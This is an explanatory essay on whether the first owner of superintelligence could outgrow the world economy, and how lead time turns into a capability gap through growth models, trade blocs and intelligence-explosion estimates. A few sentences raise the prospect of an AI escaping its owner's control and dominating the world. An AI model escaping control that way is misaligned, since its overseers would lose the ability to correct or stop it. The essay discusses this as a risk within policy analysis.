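# Whether a superintelligence could let its owner outgrow the rest of the world, and how long a lead that would take

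## What it means to outgrow the world, and what counts as a lead

An economy outgrows the world when it grows faster than everyone else combined until it produces nearly all of the world's output. No country has done this. The United States, the largest economy, produces about a quarter of the total. Some researchers think the first country or company to own a sufficiently powerful AI could do it, and that the outcome might depend on whether its nearest rival built the same thing three months or three years later. Others think the lead would disappear before it made much difference, or that it would give its owner less power than the output figures suggest.

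Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. OpenAI's charter requires only that it outperform people at most economically valuable work. This lower standard is the relevant one for an argument about growth, which depends on whether AI can replace paid labour.

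Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon calls this sort of phrase "more of a placeholder than a definition", because nobody can describe in advance an ability that people lack. He has a point, but the growth argument depends only on what superintelligence would speed up (research, engineering, running factories), not on how it would think. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from present-day models to superintelligence, so his claims about AGI apply to that whole range.

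An intelligence explosion is a sharp speed-up in AI progress that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on until people were far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later thought that reaching superintelligence this way might take days or even hours. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* puts the time at months to years for systems like present-day language models, which need long training runs. A software intelligence explosion is one that comes from better algorithms and training alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It could start sooner than one that needs new chip factories.

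### Four kinds of advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its central term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its "level of technological and other advantages" is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Even being the strongest power of the age is not enough. Bostrom also separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. The closest case in history is probably the American nuclear lead of the late 1940s and early 1950s, when only the US had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. Eisenhower balked at the death toll ("There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets"), and Soviet bombers and missiles then ended the American lead, so nobody found out whether it was decisive.

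A decisive military advantage is the narrower ability to defeat the armed forces of states that lack the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for superintelligence to provide this advantage. It must raise military capability in a leap, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual rise, and it must undo nuclear deterrence. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition's technology was decisive against Iraq, but it did not make the nuclear-armed Soviet Union conquerable.

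Most leads in business are ordinary first-mover advantages that wear off. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google. A year and a half later Google was competing seriously, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024).

A head start may sometimes last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses its title to mean a state of competition in which feedback keeps widening an early economic lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. Suppose a country's AI earns enough to pay for more data centres than its rival can afford. Those data centres run more AI, which earns the money for still more data centres. The leader doesn't need a superweapon for this, and may not want to dominate anyone. Sytsma defines the advantage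 as a capacity that comes from unequal resources, and treats intent as a separate question.

### Dominance without an attack

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explored how a country could turn a technological lead into world domination through economic growth rather than military conquest, the more obvious route. The leading country in his scenario grows by building robots, factories and power stations, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Its lead widens because AI lets it turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so its growth rate keeps rising (economists call this superexponential growth).

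An economy can outgrow its rivals even while they grow. If two economies start at the same size and one quadruples while the other grows a thousandfold, the slower one's share of their combined output falls from a half to 0.4 per cent.

This also makes outgrowing hard to counter. An alliance that would go to war over an invasion has no agreed response to another country's growth rate, and the leader never does any one thing that obviously calls for a response. Davidson's claim about norms holds better for the growth itself than for what a leader might do to protect it. Other countries could well regard it as hostile if the leader refused to trade with whole regions or claimed the resources of space for itself. Davidson sets aside the possibility that they would intervene by force.

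The growth required depends on the owner's initial share of world output. An economy that starts with a quarter reaches half once its output has tripled relative to the rest of the world's. To reach 99 per cent, roughly the share Davidson has in mind, its output must grow about 300-fold relative to the rest of the world's. Sytsma's threshold for the most extreme outcomes is similar. It is a hundredfold gap in income, which would give the leader 99 per cent of joint output if the two blocs had equal populations.

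A small company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest passage of Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely, and added in the discussion below the guide that even such an increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output.

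### Lead time and capability gap

A lead can be measured as lead time or as a capability gap. Lead time is the number of months or years between the leader reaching a capability and a rival reaching it. The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's capability, productivity or power to the rival's at a given moment.

The same lead in time can produce a small or large lead in size, depending on the growth rate. For example, suppose weed gets into one of two identical ponds a week before the other. If the weed doubles its area every month, the first pond has less than a fifth more weed than the second, until the first runs out of room. If the weed doubles every day, the first pond has 128 times as much.

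How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. In Grace's summary of Bostrom, leading projects in some historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The faster the leader progresses to superintelligence, the larger the gap in capability that the same lead time would produce. A rival that began the same process before the leader had finished might still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and that a lead of only months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

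Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there may be no level of AI capability that lets its holder dominate anyone even one level below, though advocates of racing seem to imagine there is one. In their example, a country at level 30 could perhaps dominate a rival at level 15 but still be unable to dominate one at level 29. If progress is that smooth, a rival only has to stay close behind to avoid being dominated.

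The size of a lead also depends on what is measured. Sytsma tracks three gaps separately: how good each side's AI is, how widely its economy uses that AI, and how much hardware it has to run it on. A country could be a year ahead in models but behind in power stations. Outsiders can most easily observe a lead in models, because companies release them and publish scores. But the argument about outgrowing the world is about output, and a lead in models does not translate into a lead in output at any fixed rate.

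### The argument in five premises

Advocates rarely set the case out in full. It needs at least these premises:

1. The owner controls the superintelligence, which does what the country or company that built it wants.
2. The superintelligence speeds up the owner's growth well beyond anything its rivals can manage without one.
3. Intelligence becomes physical output. Better designs turn into robots, factories and power stations, and these build more of the same, in what the literature calls an industrial explosion.
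4. Rivals do not catch up in time, either by building their own superintelligence or through technological diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader by trade, copying, leaks or theft.
5. Rivals cannot stop the leader, or choose not to. They do not wreck its data centres, attack it, or succeed at resource denial, which means keeping it from the chips, materials, energy, markets or territory it needs to grow.

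If all five hold for long enough, the owner ends up with nearly all the world's output.

Some of the premises are in tension with each other. A very fast intelligence explosion supports premise 4 because it gives rivals less time. But it weakens premise 1 because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, the theoretical risk of losing control is highest when gains are extremely rapid. If the AI escaped its owner's control, it might dominate the world, but its owner would not. A very fast explosion also weakens premise 5, since a rival that believes it is about to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to strike while it still can.

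Premise 3 is a separate worry. Fearon points out that a brilliant AI-made design for a drone swarm still has to go through factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions" before it becomes a working force. Much the same is true of a robot design.

The most important counterargument for lead time concerns premise 4. A rival that reaches the same capability some months later can then use the same methods and grow in the same way, so the leader's advantage is limited to what it built up in the meantime. If the leader's output doubled once a year, a six-month lead would make it about 40 per cent larger than it would have been without the lead, far less than a factor of 300. The rival could also have allies. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) sets out to answer the objection that there will always be other projects only slightly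 less powerful than the leader, and that they will form coalitions against it.

There are three ways around this cap. The leader's output could double so fast that a lead of a few months is enough. Growth could be superexponential, in which case the larger economy may keep pulling away even after the rival has the same technology. Or the leader could use its lead to prevent the rival from ever getting the technology.

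### Who believes it

Aschenbrenner is the most confident. He expects superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and thinks the leaders' output would far exceed everyone else's within a decade at most. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts him among the adherents of a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree with the dominance camp about the pace of AI but deny premise 1. The third group expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the balance of power.

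Davidson is more tentative. He thinks the leading AI country likely could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the US and its allies outgrowing authoritarian countries. He considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company would outgrow the world.

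Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were gradual, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A few months later, he wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key step in the argument was flawed, and offered a repaired version. He has since co-written a plan for delaying superintelligence through openness between the US and China.

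The doubters object to different steps in the argument. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reason from earlier general-purpose technologies. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that advances in AI will quickly lead to military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it an open question whether anyone could get far enough ahead, because models could be stolen, projects sabotaged, or control of the AI lost. They concede that none of these reasons is conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the value of racing only modestly.

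Fearon's objection is different because it applies even if the growth happens. He argues that even massive AI-driven growth gives a country no meaningful military advantage over an adversary with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. North Korea has a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces keep it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, all five premises could hold and the leader could own nearly everything the world produces, yet still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed country with a fraction of one per cent of the leader's output.

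## Why the larger economy could end up with nearly everything

As long as two economies grow at the same percentage rate, neither can outgrow the other. American output is about eight times British output, and if both keep doubling every 30 years or so, American output will still be about eight times as large in a century. Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that AGI could change this by making a bigger economy grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one.

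### How size could speed up growth

An economy today can turn its output into machines and buildings more easily than into workers. If it doubles its factories but not its workforce, its output less than doubles. AI and robots that could do people's jobs would remove this limit, because the economy could use its output to build more of them, and they could then produce more output.

The idea comes partly from history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, pointed out that the growth of world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, extra output supported extra people, who produced more. The loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children, and for the past 150 years income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate. Robots would restore the loop, since a richer economy can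 build more of them.

However, machines that build machines produce superexponential growth only if the number each can build in a year rises. If that number stays constant, the economy grows exponentially, though perhaps very fast. Trammell and Korinek (2023) worked through this in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, for the case where machines can replace people in all production. In their illustration of superexponential growth, the robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

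Superexponential growth does not necessarily let one country outgrow another. If both countries' robots improved at the same pace, both economies would grow at the same rising rate and their shares would not change. The larger economy gains share only if its size helps it improve its technology faster, for instance by paying for more research, and if its rival cannot copy the results. Davidson therefore starts with countries that neither trade nor learn from each other.

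Whether a larger economy grows faster depends on how quickly research gets harder. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, output is proportional to AK^α, where A is technology and K is capital (machines of all kinds). Technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to K^ξ/A^β, so more machines speed up research, while β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed population, the model has growth accelerating towards infinite output in finite time if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β. They cite an estimate for human research that would put ξ at a third of β, in which case α would have to exceed two-thirds. Capital's share of income, which equals α in this model, is about one-third today but would approach one if machines did nearly all the work. If the inequality ran the other way, growth would slow as an economy got bigger and the smaller country would gain ground.

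### Two blocs on the same curve

The simplest equation in which size speeds up growth is

dY/dt = kY²

where Y is a bloc's output and k is a constant. The bloc's percentage growth rate is kY, so a bloc twice the size grows at twice the rate. If output starts at Y0, the solution is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Davidson uses this curve, a hyperbola, for his graphs. The denominator reaches zero at time 1/(kY0), where the curve goes vertical. A bloc that starts larger reaches that point sooner.

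The equation has some historical support. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer studied a million years of population and economic growth and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population (recounted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). But his finding was about the whole world over time. It does not show that large countries outgrow small ones, and in recent history they have not consistently done so.

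Suppose two closed blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is set so that at first the larger grows by 3 per cent a year and the smaller by 2 per cent. The larger bloc would reach its asymptote after 33 years and four months, and the smaller after 50 years.

| Time passed | Part of the way to the larger bloc's asymptote | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
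| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 16 years 8 months | 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 30 years | 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 years | 99% | 6,000 | about 118 | 98% |

A larger k would shorten the timetable, but the outputs and shares would be the same at each stage. Most of the growth comes at the end. After 30 years the larger bloc takes 20 months to double its output, and after 33 years it takes two months.

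The smaller bloc's output nearly triples, which is good by ordinary standards. It follows the same curve as the larger bloc, 16 years and eight months later. That lag stays constant, but as growth speeds up, the larger bloc's output doubles more times within it.

Davidson uses a simpler version of this to work out how fast growth must become. At today's 3 per cent growth, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both countries eventually double their output every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times the rival's, or more than 99 per cent of their joint output. His argument therefore needs growth to reach roughly 40 per cent a year. He thinks that with the best possible technology both AI labour and factories could double in weeks.

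### What happens at the asymptote

The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output at its asymptote, meaning that output would pass every finite level before that date if the equation kept holding. Ord is not sure that anyone who works with such models believes they hold all the way up. Real growth would reach some limit first, and the curve would flatten. Until then, the equation could still describe growth well, just as exponential growth describes a young population that has not yet run short of food.

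World shares therefore depend on how much growth happens before the equation fails. If the larger bloc starts with 60 per cent of joint output, it must grow 16-fold to reach 90 per cent and about 200-fold to reach 99 per cent. If it hit a ceiling after growing tenfold, it would have 86 per cent, and the smaller bloc would still be growing. Davidson accepts that other countries would eventually catch up with a leader that had no better technology left to develop, unless it had already taken something they could not get later, such as most of the resources of space.

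The larger economy can also pull away without any asymptote. Ord shows that growth can be superexponential forever and still be finite at every date. Each round of improvement takes time, because somebody has to design, train or build the next generation. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, there is no asymptote, however big the improvements are. Ord is writing about AI capability, not economic output, but robots also need time to build robots.

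Ord thinks it plausible that AI progress would speed up while machines took over from human researchers, then settle at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off. If economies followed this course, the larger one would increase its share only until both were growing at that fast exponential rate. Their shares would then stay constant, with the larger economy's perhaps well short of 99 per cent.

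### Trade and the need for half of world output

Countries trade, so the economy that grows as a unit is the trading bloc. This is a serious problem for the US, which has about a quarter of world output. If it acted alone, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining three-quarters. In the toy equation, that bloc's output would grow from 75 to 750, while American output would grow only from 25 to about 36, less than 5 per cent of the total.

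Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. It could then refuse to trade with the others and still outgrow them. He assumes that the whole world gets the new technology at the same time, and that everyone outside the leading country trades as a single bloc. The threshold is lower if either assumption fails. A leader with 40 per cent could outgrow two rival blocs that each had 30 per cent and did not trade with each other. If better technology let the leader grow twice as fast as a rival of the same size, it would need only a third of world output.

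Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could bargain its way up to half by making separate deals with members of the other bloc. If the talks failed, its share would shrink towards zero, so it has little leverage. Dividing the gains from trade so that everybody's share stays the same would also be an obvious fair deal. The US has traded with the world for a century without getting a majority of world output.

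A lead in AI might give the US most of world output by raising American output before other countries had comparable systems. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. Multiplying the American share of 25 per cent by eight would give an impossible 200 per cent, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which is 1 to 3. An eightfold increase would make the ratio 8 to 3 and give the US 8/11 of the total, or a little over 70 per cent.

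This is a weak basis for a forecast, because Britain's rise took 400 years, most of them before the industrial revolution, and ended with Britain producing less than a tenth of world output. But the US could reach half of world output with a smaller rise, by tripling its output relative to everyone else's. China, which produces about 20 per cent, would have to quadruple its output relative to the rest. A British-sized rise would take China to two-thirds, and Davidson thinks this is more likely if building superintelligence needs a huge industrial effort.

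The US and its allies may already have a majority. Davidson counts about 25 per cent for the US, 15 for the EU, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. The total is 50.5 per cent, so on his rounded figures the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left. He leaves out some allies, such as South Korea, which would add a little.

Such a narrow majority would also take far longer to turn into dominance. In the toy equation, a bloc has to grow about 60-fold to reach 99 per cent of world output if it starts with 73 per cent, but nearly 5,000-fold if it starts with 50.5 per cent. Any limit on physical growth is therefore much more likely to stop a bloc with a bare majority than one with a large majority.

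### Doing without other countries' goods

The toy equation treats output as a single quantity. A real economy needs particular things (chips, solar panels, roads, robots), and no country makes all of them. For example, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the US cut itself off, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips.

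Davidson thinks a leader could survive a sudden end to trade. Suppose the US produces more than half of world output when it stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of what it was. The US would still produce more than half, and would go on to outgrow the others.

The result depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. If US output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's fell only from 40 to 30, the US would be the smaller economy. Which side lost more would depend on who made the inputs that were hardest to replace, and a country's share of world output is a poor guide to that.

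The US could instead decouple gradually, replacing foreign suppliers one at a time while still buying from the others. Its output would never fall, though it would grow more slowly than it could have. Davidson finds this especially plausible. He argues that a government would accept a few weeks or months of slower growth in return for lasting dominance, particularly if its economy was already growing at an unprecedented rate. An economy could recover from a threefold loss in about 19 months if output doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. But most of the loss would come early, before growth was that fast.

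A sudden break and gradual decoupling give the leader different kinds of bargaining power. A sudden break is useful mainly as a threat. If the leader would outgrow the others even after a break, it can demand a deal that spares everybody the loss and still leaves it growing faster than they do. The threat is believable only if the leader could do without their goods. Gradual decoupling makes the threat more believable as the leader replaces each supplier, but it also warns the other countries and gives them time to find substitutes for what they buy from the leader.

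A supplier with a monopoly has bargaining power too. If a company like ASML expected a second country to have AI as good as the leader's within six months, it could refuse the leader's terms and wait. Its position would be much weaker if the second country were five years behind. The leader's need for such suppliers therefore makes a short lead less useful, but it doesn't make outgrowing the world impossible.

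### Why the winners might fear a second round

Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and a smaller group could do it again. Anyone who joins the first bloc has almost an even chance of being outgrown in the next round. Davidson suggests that people who foresaw this might prefer that nobody outgrew anybody.

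Foresight might not save all of the losers, though. Suppose everyone wants above all to avoid being left behind. Two equal partners are safe from each other because neither has a majority. A group of three is unsafe because two can abandon the third. A group of four is safe because three would have to act together to abandon the fourth, and they would then be an unsafe group of three. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe, so 64 of the 100 could outgrow the other 36 without fearing a further split.

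One of Davidson's four replies is that people may simply take the risk, as coup leaders do even though a successful coup makes the next one easier. Some people would, but outgrowing the world needs the cooperation of half its economy, while a coup needs only a small group of conspirators.

He finds a bloc with a shared ideology more convincing. Democracies could agree to outgrow dictatorships and reasonably expect no similar cause to divide them later. This might hold for a while, but once they succeeded, they would no longer have a common opponent. The US would also start with nearly half of the allied bloc's output. If its lead in AI raised that share above half, it could outgrow its allies on its own, and they could foresee this.

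AI could also help countries make binding promises never to split the bloc. Nobody has such a technology yet. If it existed, it would solve the problem for the bloc's members, but they could equally use it to make a binding agreement with everyone else that no country would outgrow the rest.

Davidson's other favoured reply is that the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop one half of the economy from breaking away from the other. This is the strongest of the four replies, because governments already have that power. But it applies only to a country that produces more than half of world output by itself, and no country does. The allied bloc might already be large enough, but it has no common government.

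### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They typically forecast that the US economy would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year. The survey also asked them to imagine very rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI could run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people. Even then, the median forecast for 2050 was growth of only 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent.

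This is far below the 40 per cent a year that Davidson's argument needs. If the US grew one percentage point faster than everyone else, its share of world output would take about 110 years to rise from a quarter to a half. In the accompanying working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median growth forecast without the rapid-progress assumption is 2.5 per cent in every group surveyed, including employees of AI companies.

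Some of the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others noted that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That last reason is not very strong, since no country has ever had machines that could replace nearly all its workers. The delays in building infrastructure and adopting new technology are harder to dismiss, because they could slow growth even after such machines existed.

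*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a more precise reason for expecting a slow start. It treats production as a chain of essential tasks, so the scarcest task limits total output. Making software almost free therefore adds little to output while people still have to do other essential tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these essential tasks.

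Jones and Tonetti simulated the US economy with automation continuing at its historical pace, and growth reached only 2.5 per cent by 2075. They also simulated an extreme case in which AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. This produced a vertical asymptote, but not until around 2060, when machines took over the last human tasks.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much earlier date. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other fields leads to an asymptote within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Both groups of economists think explosive growth is possible, and they differ mainly over how long people will remain necessary. If people remain necessary for decades,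 a leader could have a majority of world output and still see its share hardly change for most of that time.

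## What a lead of a few months is worth when progress speeds up

The value of a head start depends on how fast progress is during it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore compared the usual lead of one project over the next with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be overwhelmingly far ahead. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible.

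To estimate the usual lead, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both Cold War superpowers regarded as important.

| Technology | First to have it | Approximate lead over the other superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | US | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | US | 4 months |
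| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US | 60 months |

Bostrom took a few months to a few years as typical. Six cases from a single rivalry are weak evidence, and none of the leads falls between four months and three years. He also suggested that mathematical inventions might be a better comparison for AI, because they don't need new physical infrastructure. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

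A lead of a few months can grow into a large gap in capability even when two projects' takeoffs overlap. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. After nine months the leader reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Three months later it has a strong superintelligence, and the rival is still three months from its own crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Grace pointed out that if outsiders make most of the improvements before the crossover, the rest of the world is probably advancing about as fast as the leader until then. Most of the gap would therefore open in the last few months.

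Under one of Bostrom's equations, a six-month lead could make the leader about 260 times as capable as its rival. Capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, doubles again in the 7.5 months after it, and reaches a thousand times its crossover level just before month 18. By then, a rival following the same curve six months behind would have not quite quadrupled its capability since its own crossover.

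### Whether a gradual takeoff would be enough

Kokotajlo based his 2019 argument for a decisive lead in a gradual takeoff on military history. He applied the Elo rating system from chess to war. In chess, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of around 1910. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

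If AI sped up progress to 10 times its pace in the Industrial Revolution, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. At 100 times the Industrial Revolution's pace, a lead of about four months should be worth as much. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff.

This comparison is hypothetical, since no country in that period was 30 years ahead of all the others. In his example, the leading project's one-year lead narrows to six months, which he mistakenly equates with 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. His own multiples give 5 to 50 years, so a six-month lead would match a 30-year lead only if progress had sped up at least 60-fold.

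Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he described in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, it is a year behind. If it gains 1,000 a year, it is only about five weeks behind. The leader would then have to hoard ten times as many ideas to stay a year ahead.

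He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one sets off three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the first car stays three seconds ahead. This is what happens if each project makes all its own discoveries. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks a lot even though the distance grows a little.

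A company that does only a small part of the world's AI research would struggle to keep its lead as progress sped up. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano, who had disputed the original argument, agreed that a major country might gain such an advantage, but not that a company might.

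### Turning months into multiples

The simplest case is the one without the wind. The rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, but later by a time T. The capability gap is then the leader's output now divided by its own output a time T ago. If output doubles every D months and T is also in months, the gap is

2^(T/D)

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lead.

| Output doubles every | Gap with a 1-month lead | Gap with a 3-month lead | Gap with a 6-month lead | Lead needed for a 300-fold gap |
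|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 8 years 3 months |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 2 years 1 month |
| Month | 2 | 8 | 64 | 8 months |
| Week | 20 | 8,192 | 67 million | 8 weeks |

For the US to go from a quarter of world output to 99 per cent, the ratio of its output to everyone else's would have to rise about 300-fold. At today's growth of 3 per cent a year, a six-month lead would raise that ratio by 1.5 per cent. A six-month lead would make a large difference only if output doubled in weeks or a few months.

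If the doubling time stays constant, the gap stays constant too. If growth keeps speeding up, the gap keeps widening. On the hyperbola from the last section, the leader's output is proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date of its asymptote. The rival's asymptote comes T later, so its output is proportional to 1/(t* + T − t). Dividing the first by the second gives

1 + T/(t* − t)

Under hyperbolic growth, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.5 one year before its asymptote, 7 one month before and 27 one week before. The factor passes 300 only in the last 15 hours. The lead becomes overwhelming only just before the asymptote, when the equation is least likely to hold.

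These ratios make sense for output, or for the number of AI workers a project can run, but they are harder to interpret for intelligence. As Ord points out, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. If one program's odds of beating another were 64 to 1, its rating would be about 720 points higher. We could describe that gap as a ratio of 64 or a difference of 720, and we have no basis in the programs themselves for choosing between the two.

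### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose the leader reaches a ceiling beyond which it cannot improve. A rival six months behind keeps improving and reaches the same ceiling six months later. The leader has those six months to use its advantage.

The advantage may shrink early or late in that period, depending on how output grows. If output doubles every month, the rival has 1/64 of the leader's output when the leader hits the ceiling, 1/8 three months later and 1/2 after five months. With hyperbolic growth, the rival stays far behind for longer. If it has 1/300 of the leader's output when the leader hits the ceiling, it still has only 1/150 after three months and about 1/50 after five.

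To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those months to claim resources permanently or stop the rival's project. Software and the economy might also reach their ceilings at different times, so a rival that had caught up in software could still be behind in factories.

All of this assumes the rival follows the leader's curve. It might not, because it could copy the leader's work, or because the leader might slow down to make its AI safe. The most important reason is unequal compute, meaning the chips on which AI trains and runs. Suppose the leader needs 20 months to get from fully automated research to the ceiling, and research speed is proportional to compute. A rival that starts six months later with half the compute needs 40 months, so it finishes 26 months behind. If it has twice the leader's compute, it needs 10 months and finishes four months ahead. A lead in models can therefore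 be worth much more or much less than the formulas predict, depending on who has more compute.

### Whether software alone could speed up tenfold

Doubling every month would take something like an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assess whether better software alone could cause one. Their co-authors include Davidson and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

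The estimate starts with the number of researchers that AI could replace. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and current AI systems use about half a million on a research task that would take a person up to a day. If AI matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power per task than it does now, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

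More researchers produce better software, which lets the same chips run still more researchers. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. The parameter λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress, and β again measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer.

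The values of r come from estimates by the researchers Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which means that each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the current doubling time for training efficiency, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

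If progress reached ten times today's pace and stayed there for six months, a six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's rate. That is about 13 doublings of software efficiency, or a 10,000-fold difference. The lead would be worth less when progress first reached that pace, because progress would have been slower over the preceding months. By the same equation, it would then equal about two years of progress at today's rate, and the leader's software would be roughly 35 times as efficient as its rival's.

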